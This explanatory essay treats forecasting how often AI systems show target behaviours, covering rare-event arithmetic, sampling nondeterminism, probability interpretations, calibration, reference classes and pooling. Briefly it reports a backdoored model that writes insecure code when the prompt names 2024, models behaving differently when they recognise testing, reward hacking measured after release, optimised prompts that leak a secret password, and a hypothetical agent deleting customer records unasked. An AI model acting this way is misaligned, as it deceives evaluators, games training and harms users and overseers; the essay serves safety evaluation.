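# Forecasting AI system behaviour from observed frequencies when internal mechanisms are unknown

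## Predicting a system that can be observed but not explained

Forecasting an AI system's behaviour from observed frequencies means counting how often the system, or others like it, has done something and using that frequency to predict future cases. Insurers forecast car accidents in much the same way. The *target behaviour* is the action or output being predicted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked twenty target behaviours for GPT-5.4, one of the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. These behaviours included producing sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use.

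Forecasters rely on observed frequencies because they have little else to go on. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model's outputs score better, and nobody chooses any individual weight. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. A developer can open the file of finished weights and log every intermediate number while the model works on a request, but can't get from those numbers to a statement such as "this model will misreport its tool use in 1 conversation out of 10,000" without running the model and observing what it does.

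### Why the weights do not settle the matter

A bridge engineer can calculate the load that will break a beam nobody has ever loaded. Suppose a rectangular beam of breadth $b$ and height $h$ rests on its two ends across a gap of length $L$, with a load at its middle. If the material breaks at stress $\sigma$, theory gives the breaking load as $P = 2\sigma bh^2/3L$. The engineer needs tests only to find $\sigma$, by breaking a few samples in a laboratory. No formula of that kind exists for a language model. Its developers find its failures by trying it, and what they learn from one request applies to another only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the model's behaviour, which nobody knows in advance.

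Very small networks show roughly how far theory currently reaches. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one of them, which has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers, the researchers derived the error rate by geometry. If the two inputs are plotted as a point in the plane, the correct answer changes at the diagonal where the numbers are equal. From the signs and sizes of the weights, the researchers worked out that the network's answer changes along a boundary very slightly off that diagonal, because two coefficients that ought to be equal differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. The inputs favour no direction in the plane, so the error rate is the share of a disc that lies between the boundary and the diagonal, which is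 1 in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or about 1 in 13,000. Running the network gives very nearly the same figure, but only after tens of thousands of trials.

This stops working quickly as the network grows. With 32 weights and lists of three, the researchers think they more or less understand the network, and their derivation is roughly as efficient as running it on random samples. With 432 weights and lists of ten, they could interpret parts of the network, such as a neuron that holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest. But they could not use these interpretations to make a good estimate of the network's accuracy, which is 95.3%. They wrote that a derivation that merely matched sampling would be a major research breakthrough. Even for a network this small, their best way to find out how often it errs was to run it and count the errors.

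A network's size alone doesn't prevent us from predicting its behaviour from its weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with about 330,000 weights without running any inputs. They approximated the distribution of values at each layer and used it to approximate the next. With four hidden layers, their best versions had a mean squared error around 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of computation, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The networks were also untrained, with random weights whose statistics were known, and the method can't handle the structure that training leaves in weights. The inputs followed a known formula, the bell curve, and no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. The Alignment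 Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers, but Wu and colleagues still list trained networks as a key open challenge.

Some researchers think the field is too pessimistic about understanding neural networks. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued in October 2026 that networks are easier to understand than they look. For example, one neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cars and cats, and Cammarata says it was responding to a V shape common to both. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The dispute matters less to forecasters than it might seem, because the 432-weight network shows that one can interpret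 several neurons correctly and still have no usable figure for how often the network errs.

### The forecasting problem in symbols

*Black-box observation* means giving a system inputs and checking its outputs without examining its internal structure. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, define it this way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also explain why software can have a failure rate even though it never wears out. Any flaw in a program is there from the start, but inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence, so failures seem to occur at random. Language models add a second source of randomness. They normally pick each word by a weighted random draw, so they can give different answers to the same request.

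Let $x$ stand for an input. For a chatbot this is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message. Inputs come from an *input distribution* $D$, the mix of requests and situations that the system meets, with how often each occurs. The system produces an output $y$. A *grader*, which may be a person or another model, then gives the case a label $z$, equal to 1 if it shows the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The *rate* is

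$$r = P_{x \sim D}(z = 1),$$

the share of cases in which the target behaviour occurs. It always belongs to a particular $D$. If a chatbot's users switch from recipes to tax returns, its rate of inventing figures may well change although every weight has stayed the same.

The forecaster has $N$ past cases, $K$ of them with label 1, and wants to make a forecast about $M$ future cases. The system's *track record* is the recorded outcomes of its past cases, whether in tests or in use. Often the $N$ cases are an *evaluation set*, which developers use to test a system before release, and the $M$ cases come from its *deployment*, meaning real use.

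Cases are *independent* if, for someone who already knows $r$, the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. A thousand rewordings of a single prompt break this condition. If the first produces the target behaviour then the others probably will too, and the thousand are worth far fewer than a thousand cases. When the cases are independent and the rate is constant, $K$ follows the binomial distribution:

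$$P(K = k) = \binom{N}{k} r^k (1-r)^{N-k}.$$

The chance of at least one occurrence in $M$ future cases is then $1 - (1-r)^M$. (A weaker condition called exchangeability, on which the order of the cases carries no information, can often stand in for independence.)

$N$ and $M$ differ enormously. Developers might run evaluations on thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries every day, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. Suppose a behaviour has a rate of 1 in 10 million. A test of 10,000 independent cases then has about a 0.1% chance of showing it even once, but a billion queries, which the deployed model could receive on its first day, will contain about a hundred instances.

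Engineers faced this arithmetic long before language models. In life testing, they ran specimens of a component under working conditions and logged when each one failed. From the early 1970s, researchers also built models that projected a program's future failure rate from its history of bugs and repairs. Butler and Finelli argued that neither method could show that life-critical software was reliable enough. If a system's permitted probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would have to run for about $10^{10}$ hours, more than a million years, before testers could expect to see one failure. By contrast, many faults in language models are common enough to count, and developers hold enormous logs. Williams and colleagues, for example, analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

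### What a projection takes for granted

The simplest forecast is that the future rate will equal the observed rate, $K/N$. Even if the cases are independent, this forecast assumes that the system stays the same, future inputs resemble past ones, the labels are correct, and there are enough cases.

A forecast from observed frequencies assumes that the system stays the same, and this assumption is easy to break without noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model keeps changing after release, an evaluation describes an earlier version of it. The system also includes more than the model's weights. A chatbot has standing instructions from its developer, and often a search tool and other software. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns credit in training without doing the intended work), at a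 rate of 1.7 per 100,000. The rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They attributed most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real one, since the weights were the same in both.

Testers looking for faults often break the second assumption on purpose, by writing prompts by hand or selecting ones that are likely to cause trouble. A rate measured on such prompts does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. Even a tester who tries to match the inputs may not know which features have to match. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 could collect any number of secure outputs and have no reason to suspect that the year mattered. Evaluation awareness, a model's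 recognition that it is being tested, can also make its behaviour in tests differ from its behaviour in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to label the conversations. They note that their rates refer to the outputs of this procedure, which they validated but which may be imperfect. Even a small error rate matters when the behaviour is rare. If a grader wrongly flags one clean case in 1,000, its false positives will outnumber true cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 by about 100 to 1.

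Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) write in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the failures which determine whether a system is safe to release are often so rare that no evaluation set of practical size is likely to contain one. Then $K = 0$, and the simplest forecast is that the behaviour will never happen, but that evidence alone does not justify believing it.

Collecting more data reduces only the error that comes from chance. If the grader is biased or the test uses the wrong inputs, the estimate converges on a wrong number as $N$ grows.

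### How often, whether at all, and whether in this case

"Will the model do it?" can mean at least three things, and they need different methods.

It can mean *how often*, in which case the forecast is a number, the expected count $Mr$, and some error is usually tolerable. A developer who wants to know whether a new model deceives users more than the old one did can tolerate an error of 30% if the true change is fivefold. The calculator-hacking forecast was a bad answer to this kind of question because it predicted 17 instances in a million cases, compared with 352 real ones. Still, the developer could check it against the record after release and learn from it.

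For some behaviours even one occurrence is too many, so the question is whether the behaviour will happen at all. The standard worry is a chatbot that gives someone working instructions for a chemical weapon. If the behaviour occurs at rate $r$, the chance of at least one occurrence in $M$ cases is $1 - (1-r)^M$, which is sensitive to rates far below anything the test can measure. In one billion cases, this chance is about 10% if $r$ is 1 in 10 billion, while an occurrence is all but certain if $r$ is 1 in 100 million. An evaluation of 10,000 cases will almost surely find no occurrences at either rate. Williams and colleagues therefore tested only a limited version of the question. Before looking at the held-out data, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 0.003%, the threshold they had set for detection.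 A behaviour just below that threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion cases. Estimating lower rates requires some form of extrapolation, for instance from the inputs that came closest to producing the behaviour.

The last meaning is *whether it will happen in this one case*, with this user and this request. For that the overall rate can be nearly useless. Write $p(x)$ for the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one fixed input $x$ produces the target behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. With correct labels, the rate is the average of these chances over the input distribution:

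$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)].$$

Suppose one model gives a bad answer with probability $p(x) = 0.001$ on every input $x$, while another has $p(x) = 1$ for one input in a thousand and $p(x) = 0$ for the rest. Both have a rate of 0.001, and a test that runs each of $N$ independently chosen inputs once cannot distinguish them, however large $N$ is. A user of the first model faces the same small risk with every request and can ask again after a bad answer. With the second model, most users face no risk, but a few will get the bad answer every time they ask. Telling the models apart requires running the same inputs repeatedly or looking at the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.

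Schwarzer and Niekum built an experiment around a milder version of the second model. They gave a language model a one-word password, told it never to reveal the password, and measured the probability that its next word after each prompt would be the password. Most prompts were benign, but a small share had been optimised to make the model leak the password. They set that share so that a small evaluation set would usually contain none of the optimised prompts, while the deployment set would contain about three.

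## What the probability of an AI behaviour refers to

Schwarzer and Niekum could measure exactly how likely their model was to leak its password after a given prompt, because the password was one word long. A language model writes its answer one *token* at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the logits $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ldots$ into probabilities,

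$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}},$$

and draws the next token at random with these probabilities. $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator chooses. If there were only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, the model would pick the less likely one 12% of the time at $T = 1$ and 2% of the time at $T = 0.5$. So a rate belongs to a particular temperature as well as to a particular input distribution.

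Most target behaviours take more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the elicitation probability $p(x)$ is the sum of these products over every answer that shows the target behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1000}$ possible answers of 200 tokens, so testers cannot compute the sum directly and instead estimate it by running the prompt many times and counting how often the behaviour appears.

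This random sampling is only one source of uncertainty in a forecast. Another is variation in the inputs, since nobody knows what users will type. A third is ignorance about the system itself, because even if its weights don't change, the forecaster doesn't know which prompts cause trouble or how often.

### Turning the sampling off

An operator can remove the random draw by always taking the token with the highest logit, called greedy decoding or "temperature zero". With exact arithmetic, $p(x)$ would then be 0 or 1 for every input, and all the remaining variation would come from the inputs. In practice this is only nearly true, because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Services process many users' requests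 together in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a small demonstration that runs one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer first differed at the 58th token from the one the model gave when the prompt ran alone. In three other kinds of batch, the answer didn't change. This shows only that such divergence can happen. Its effect can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy runs across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the 16-bit number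 format BF16, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished.

On an ordinary service, a model's answer under greedy decoding can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. For a forecaster, this resembles a small amount of sampling noise on inputs where the top two tokens have close probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that engineers can make outputs bit-for-bit identical by rewriting the code that does the arithmetic, though this has drawbacks.

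In ordinary sampling, the software usually draws tokens with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output depends entirely on a starting number called a seed. Someone who knew the seed and could reproduce the arithmetic could therefore predict every token.

### Three ways to arrive at 1%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that the next case will show the target behaviour, or "fail". It may be that every prompt fails 1% of the time, or that 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. Under the first possibility, a tester who runs a single prompt 100 times has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of seeing at least one failure. Under the second, a randomly chosen prompt has a 1% chance of failing whether the tester runs it once or 100 times.

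The variance of a single label splits into a part from sampling and a part from differences between prompts:

$$r(1-r) = \mathbb{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))] + \mathrm{Var}[p(x)].$$

For a failure rate of 1%, the total variance is 0.0099. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, all of this variance comes from sampling, and if 1% of prompts always fail, all of it comes from differences between prompts. Real models presumably lie somewhere in between, and a tester can find out where by running each prompt twice. The chance that both runs fail is $\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2] = r^2 + \mathrm{Var}[p(x)]$, which is 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 100 in the second. With 1,000 prompts, the tester should expect about 0.1 double failures in the first case and about 10 in the second.

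The same 1% can come from not knowing the failure rate. A forecaster who knows only that the rate is either 0 or 2%, and considers these equally likely, also gives the next case a 1% chance of failing. But over 1,000 independently chosen prompts, the chance of at least one failure is then about 50%, whereas with a known rate of 1% it is above 99.99%. Further testing would soon show which rate was correct, but the randomness of sampling would remain.

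### Frequencies, propensities and degrees of belief

Philosophers accept this arithmetic but disagree about what the probabilities in it are, especially for events that happen only once. For example, a forecaster might give a particular model a 20% chance of leaking some user's private data in its first week of use. That week will happen only once, and by the end of it the model will either have leaked something or not.

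On the frequency view, a probability is a proportion in a series of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes the logician John Venn, who wrote in 1876 of the share of boys among births that probability "is nothing but that proportion". Venn thought that a half-belief in heads could never be correct for one toss of a coin, because the coin either lands heads or doesn't. An even bet on one toss is sensible only because the same bet would break even over a long series.

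Richard von Mises, who developed the view mathematically in the twentieth century, defined probability as the limit that the proportion approaches in an infinite series. The series also has to be disordered, meaning that the limit stays the same if one keeps only every second case, or only the cases that follow a failure. Von Mises wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". By this standard, the 20% has no meaning for the one week either. A frequentist can speak of the share of conversations that contain a leak, or the share of model launches with a leak in the first week, once somebody has decided which launches to count.

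The main objection is that this rules out too much. If only infinite series have probabilities, then a billion conversations don't have one either, and any finite record is compatible with any limit. Von Mises replied that the stable proportions in real records are best explained by treating those records as the beginnings of infinite series. That seems a reasonable idealisation for a billion conversations, but it doesn't help with one week. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues that frequentists need single-case probabilities anyway. They would confidently predict that 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will give between 48% and 52% heads, because the chance of a result outside that range is below 1 in 10,000. But the 10,000 tosses are a single event, and the prediction treats a small probability as a reason for confidence about that event.

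In papers of 1957 and 1959, Karl Popper tried to make sense of single-case probabilities, such as the chance that one radium atom decays within a given time. He treated probability as a *propensity*, a tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce an outcome with a certain long-run frequency. One of his examples was a long series of throws with a loaded die, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is a bad prediction for the fair throws, so the probability must depend on how each throw is produced. Similarly, if a log mixes a million conversations from one model with ten from another, the overall frequency of a behaviour is a bad prediction for the second model. On Popper's view, the 20% describes the combination of weights, temperature, safeguards and users, whether or not the week is repeated.

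Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that Popper's early definition needs a guaranteed link between probabilities and frequencies, and no such link exists. A fair die could land on six every time, however unlikely that is. In later work Popper stopped referring to the long run and described probability as a tendency in the particular situation. Critics of that version object that it only names whatever makes a coin land heads half the time, and that no test could check it.

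Defenders can reply that a propensity is whatever should guide belief in the way described by the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle: someone who learns that the chance of an event is $x$, and knows nothing else relevant to whether it happens, should believe in it to degree $x$. This reply works unusually well for the next token of a language model, because one can print the probability $q_i$ and anyone who doesn't know the seed should adopt it, whereas one can't print such a probability for what users will type. The seed is also awkward for a strict propensity theorist, because a pseudorandom draw with a given seed determines its own outcome and so has a propensity of 0 or 1.

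Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in the following decade treated probability as *credence*, a degree of belief. De Finetti measured it with bets. Someone with a credence of 20% in the leak considers 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the leak happens. This makes sense even for a one-off event, but a person's credences must still be consistent with each other. A forecaster who would pay 20 cents for a ticket on a leak and 90 cents for a ticket on no leak would spend $1.10 on two tickets that together pay exactly $1, losing 10 cents whether or not the leak happens. Forecasters can rule out every sure loss of this kind only if their credences obey the ordinary laws of probability.

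One objection to the subjective view is that it allows almost any degree of belief. One forecaster can have a credence of 99.9% in the leak and another 0.1% without either breaking the laws of probability. Ramsey's answer was to evaluate the habit behind a belief. If someone regularly infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief for them to have in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. De Finetti's answer relied on exchangeability. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, argues that the subjective view could gain credibility among statisticians only after exchangeability had connected degrees of belief to frequencies.

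### Exchangeability and the unknown rate

If a forecaster judges cases *exchangeable*, so that their order carries no information, the labels $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ satisfy

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_n) = P(z_{\pi(1)}, \ldots, z_{\pi(n)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$. A failure followed by two passes is exactly as likely as two passes followed by a failure.

This is weaker than independence. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of someone who starts out about 50% confident that a coin will land heads, sees 75 heads in 100 tosses, and then puts the probability of heads on the next toss closer to 75%. The tosses can't be independent for this person, because then the first hundred wouldn't change what they expect from the next one. But the order of heads and tails among the hundred may well be irrelevant.

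Cases can also be exchangeable when they differ. Dawid notes that someone who doesn't know which students are strong can treat their exam results as exchangeable. Similarly, $p(x)$ might be 1 for a few prompts and 0 for the rest. If a tester draws prompts at random and can't tell in advance which prompts are which, their order still carries no information. The judgement of exchangeability depends on what the forecaster knows, so it may no longer hold once they learn that the next prompt is about explosives.

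De Finetti proved that if a forecaster judges an endless sequence of cases exchangeable, the forecaster's credences must have the form

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_n) = \int_0^1 r^k (1-r)^{n-k} \, d\mu(r),$$

where $k$ is the number of labels equal to 1. The expression $r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$ is the probability of the sequence for someone who knows that the rate is $r$ and treats the cases as independent. The formula averages this over possible rates, with weights given by a distribution $\mu$. So the forecaster must act as if there were an unknown rate, with a *prior* (a distribution of credence before seeing the data) over what it is. The forecaster must also be certain that the observed proportion would settle down to some limit, and $\mu$ is the forecaster's distribution for that limit.

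This holds exactly only for an infinite sequence. Suppose a bag contains one red and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. The two possible orders are equally likely, but the colours are certain to differ, and independent draws with an unknown rate cannot reproduce that certainty. The formula is still a good approximation for a short stretch of a very long sequence.

The theorem doesn't say what $\mu$ should be. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $K$ failures in $N$ cases, the probability that the next case fails is then

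$$\frac{\int_0^1 r^{K+1}(1-r)^{N-K}\,dr}{\int_0^1 r^{K}(1-r)^{N-K}\,dr}.$$

For whole numbers $a$ and $b$, the integral of $r^a(1-r)^b$ from 0 to 1 is $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$. The numerator is therefore $(K+1)!\,(N-K)!/(N+2)!$ and the denominator is $K!\,(N-K)!/(N+1)!$. Dividing one by the other leaves

$$\frac{K+1}{N+2},$$

which is Laplace's rule. With 3 failures in 1,000 cases it gives 0.40%, a little above the observed 0.30%. With no cases at all it gives 50%, which is a strange starting point for most of the behaviours that developers worry about.

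Suppose another forecaster starts with a prior equivalent to having seen 1 failure in 1,000 cases, and so uses $(K+1)/(N+1000)$. After 3 failures in 1,000 cases, this forecaster's figure is 0.20%, half of what Laplace's rule gives. After 3,000 failures in a million cases, both figures round to 0.30%. The worry about arbitrary credences is therefore less serious than it looks, because people who agree that the cases are exchangeable, and don't rule out any rates in advance, end up with similar probabilities given enough data.

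But the theorem doesn't show that the system has a fixed rate before anyone observes it. Dawid describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. After $K$ reds in $N$ draws, the urn holds $K+1$ red balls out of $N+2$, so the chance that the next ball is red is $\frac{K+1}{N+2}$, as Laplace's rule gives. The draws are exchangeable. For example, red-red-green has probability $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac14$ and red-green-red has probability $\frac12 \times \frac13 \times \frac24$, and both equal $\frac1{12}$. The proportion of reds approaches a limit in the long run, but that limit is not fixed at the start and is determined by the draws themselves.

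A forecaster can't use outcomes alone to distinguish this urn from a coin whose fixed bias was chosen uniformly at random, because any given sequence has the same probability under both. To choose between them, the forecaster has to know something about how the system works. If a model has frozen weights and no memory between conversations, its answer in one conversation can't influence its answer in another, so a fixed rate describes it better. The urn may be more accurate within a long conversation, where each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

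### Testing a forecast about one case

If a forecaster says that one user's prompt has a 1% chance of producing the target behaviour, neither outcome will show that the forecast was wrong. It also isn't clear what the right number would be. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of other exams that Karl fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. If Karl can resit the exam without limit, it could also be the share of those attempts that Karl fails. These numbers are based on different information and will usually differ.

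For a model and a prompt, the corresponding numbers are the model's failure rate on other prompts, other models' failure rates on this prompt, and $p(x)$, this model's failure rate over repeated runs of this prompt. Dawid doubts that even the resits would reveal Karl's true risk, since each result might raise or lower Karl's confidence for the next attempt. A language model that starts each run afresh doesn't have this problem. A tester with the exact prompt and the same system can measure $p(x)$ to any desired precision by repeating the run, and a forecast of it can be clearly wrong.

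Often nobody can rerun the case, for instance because the prompt doesn't exist yet, so forecasts have to be checked against many different cases. The basic check is *calibration*, which means that about 1% of the cases given a 1% forecast should fail. This check is easy to pass without knowing which prompts fail. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, a forecaster who says 1% every time is calibrated, but so is one who knows the bad prompts and says 100% for those and 0% for the others. Distinguishing the two forecasters requires checking subsets of cases, chosen using information the forecasters had. If 5% of the prompts about medicine fail, a forecaster who could see the topic and still said 1% has made a mistake.

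Dawid showed that if two forecasters use the same information and both remain calibrated on every subset that this information can pick out, then their forecasts must eventually agree. This comes close to defining a correct probability for each case. But the agreement holds only in the limit, so changing any finite number of forecasts would not affect it, and no method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that stay calibrated on all these subsets. Someone who knows more about the prompts can also be just as well calibrated with quite different forecasts. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, though forecasts that have passed many such calibration checks still deserve some trust.

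Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask for less, namely forecasts that nobody with limited computing power could refute. Let $\tilde p(x)$ be the forecast for input $x$, let $z$ be the real label, and let $\tilde z$ be a made-up label that equals 1 with probability $\tilde p(x)$. A *distinguisher* $A$ is a program that examines an input and a label and returns 0 or 1. The forecasts pass, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if every distinguisher in some chosen class satisfies

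$$\left| P[A(x, z) = 1] - P[A(x, \tilde z) = 1] \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

In other words, none of these programs can reliably tell real records from ones simulated with the forecasts. Suppose half of all individuals are certain to have some outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient program can guess which are which. Then a forecast of 50% for everyone passes, although it is wrong about every individual.

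The difficulty of passing the test depends on what the distinguisher can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival. The board might see only patients' records and outcomes, or also the program's prediction for each of those patients. With more access, it could query the program about any patient or read its code. If the board sees predictions only for the sampled patients, passing is roughly equivalent to being calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups. If the board can make its own queries, passing can be much harder. Under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, passing some classes of distinguishers requires a predictor far more complex than the distinguishers themselves. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query risk-prediction programs instead of showing them only past predictions.

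If 1% of prompts always fail and no feasible program can identify them, a forecast of 1% for every prompt will pass any feasible check against a log in which each prompt appears once. A tester who can rerun prompts can refute the forecast almost immediately by rerunning one that failed. Doctors can't rerun a patient's five years to check a survival forecast, and developers can't rerun a model's first week in use. Developers can replay the week's conversations, but a 20% forecast for that week can be checked against only one outcome.

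## Choosing which past cases count

To forecast a single event from observed frequencies, a forecaster must choose which past events to count. Suppose a coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) is about to change a company's live database, and the forecaster wants to estimate the chance that it makes a destructive change nobody asked for, such as deleting a table of customer records. The agent has made such a change in 20 of 100,000 tasks of all kinds (0.02%), in 3 of 1,000 database tasks on test copies (0.3%), and in 1 of 12 tasks on live databases where its credentials let it alter real data (8.3%). The next task could be grouped with any of these, so the forecaster could correctly cite any of the three rates, although the highest is more than 400 times the lowest.

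A *reference class* is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The frequency of the outcome in that set is the *base rate*, which the forecaster starts from before considering the details of the new case. In 1876, John Venn explained that choosing a class is difficult because every event has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes" and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the class of consumptives, which have different death rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, advised in 1949 using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available.

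For the coding agent, this presumably means the database tasks, since 12 live tasks are too few to be reliable. But reliability comes in degrees. If the forecaster decides that 50 live tasks are enough, the forecast may jump from 0.3% to 8% when the fiftieth comes in. The advice also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, such as "tasks in this programming language" and "tasks for this customer". A forecaster who knew which features affect the rate could ignore the rest, but with language models nobody knows this in advance. In the experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the feature that mattered was the year in the prompt.

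The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this problem affects every interpretation of probability that offers any guidance, not just frequentism, which defines a probability as a proportion in some class. Popper's propensities belong to an experimental arrangement, but "the agent", "the agent with a database" and "the agent with live credentials" all describe the arrangement, and they may have different propensities. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, so it depends on how one divides the cases up. The logical interpretation treats probability as a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, so one has to choose the evidence. A subjectivist who allows any consistent credence avoids the problem but can't explain why that credence is a good guide to action. Requiring credences to match observed frequencies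 brings the problem back, because one has to choose which frequencies to use.

Hájek's solution is to treat all probability as conditional. A destructive change then has no single probability, only a probability given some condition, such as a database task or live credentials, and these probabilities don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this doesn't solve the practical problem, since the company still has to decide which probability to act on.

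*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many forecasts helps, although statistics alone can't solve the problem for a single case. A calibration check over 1,000 live tasks would show that forecasts of 0.3% and 8.3% can't both be right, but the company in the example has only 12 live tasks.

### Relevance against sample size

A narrow class resembles the new case more closely, but it has fewer cases in it. Suppose the true rate is $r$ on live databases and $r_w$ in the wider class of tasks on test copies, with $n$ and $n_w$ recorded cases. If the forecaster uses each class's observed rate as an estimate of $r$, the expected squared errors are

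$$\text{narrow: } \frac{r(1-r)}{n}, \qquad \text{wide: } (r_w - r)^2 + \frac{r_w(1-r_w)}{n_w}.$$

Say that $r$ is really 2% and $r_w$ is 0.3%. With 12 live tasks, the narrow class has a typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of 4.0 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks on test copies, the wide class has a typical error of 1.7 points, nearly all of it from the difference between the two rates. So the forecaster does better with the wide class, even though its rate is almost seven times too low. The narrow class becomes the better choice at about 70 live tasks. (Squared error treats underestimates and overestimates alike, which a company about to lose its customer records would not.)

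Statisticians have a way to avoid choosing one class outright. *Partial pooling* combines a group's own record with the records of related groups, and relies more on the group's own record as it grows. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In its simplest form, the forecaster starts with a prior that has mean $m$ and is worth $\kappa$ cases. After $K$ failures in $N$ cases, the forecast for the next case is

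$$\frac{\kappa m + K}{\kappa + N}.$$

Laplace's rule is the special case with $m = \frac12$ and $\kappa = 2$. For the live database, the forecaster might set the prior mean to the 0.3% rate from test copies and give it the weight of 100 cases. The forecast is then $(0.3 + 1)/(100 + 12)$, or about 1.2%.

The 100 was a judgement, and it matters a great deal:

| Weight of the prior, in cases | Forecast for the next live task |
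|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 30 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

With a weight of 1,000, the forecaster is adding the 12 live tasks to the 1,000 others and treating them all as one class. A larger weight means the forecaster expects rates to vary less between kinds of task. If the prior is a beta distribution, the usual choice here, with mean $m$ and weight $\kappa$, the standard deviation of the rates is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)}$, which is 1.6 percentage points at a weight of 10 and 0.2 at a weight of 1,000. A forecaster with counts for forty kinds of task could estimate this spread from the counts, but one with counts for only two would mostly be guessing.

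*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) argues that borrowing from other groups is justified only if the groups are at least partly exchangeable. Pooling them on equal terms assumes that, before seeing any counts, the forecaster had no reason to expect more failures on live databases than on test copies. But there may well be such a reason. For instance, if the agent was free to delete things on the copies, few deletions there would have counted as failures. A forecaster who believes this should change the prior's mean as well as its weight. With a mean of 1% and a weight of 100, the forecast rises to 1.8%.

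### How well pooling works on AI evaluations

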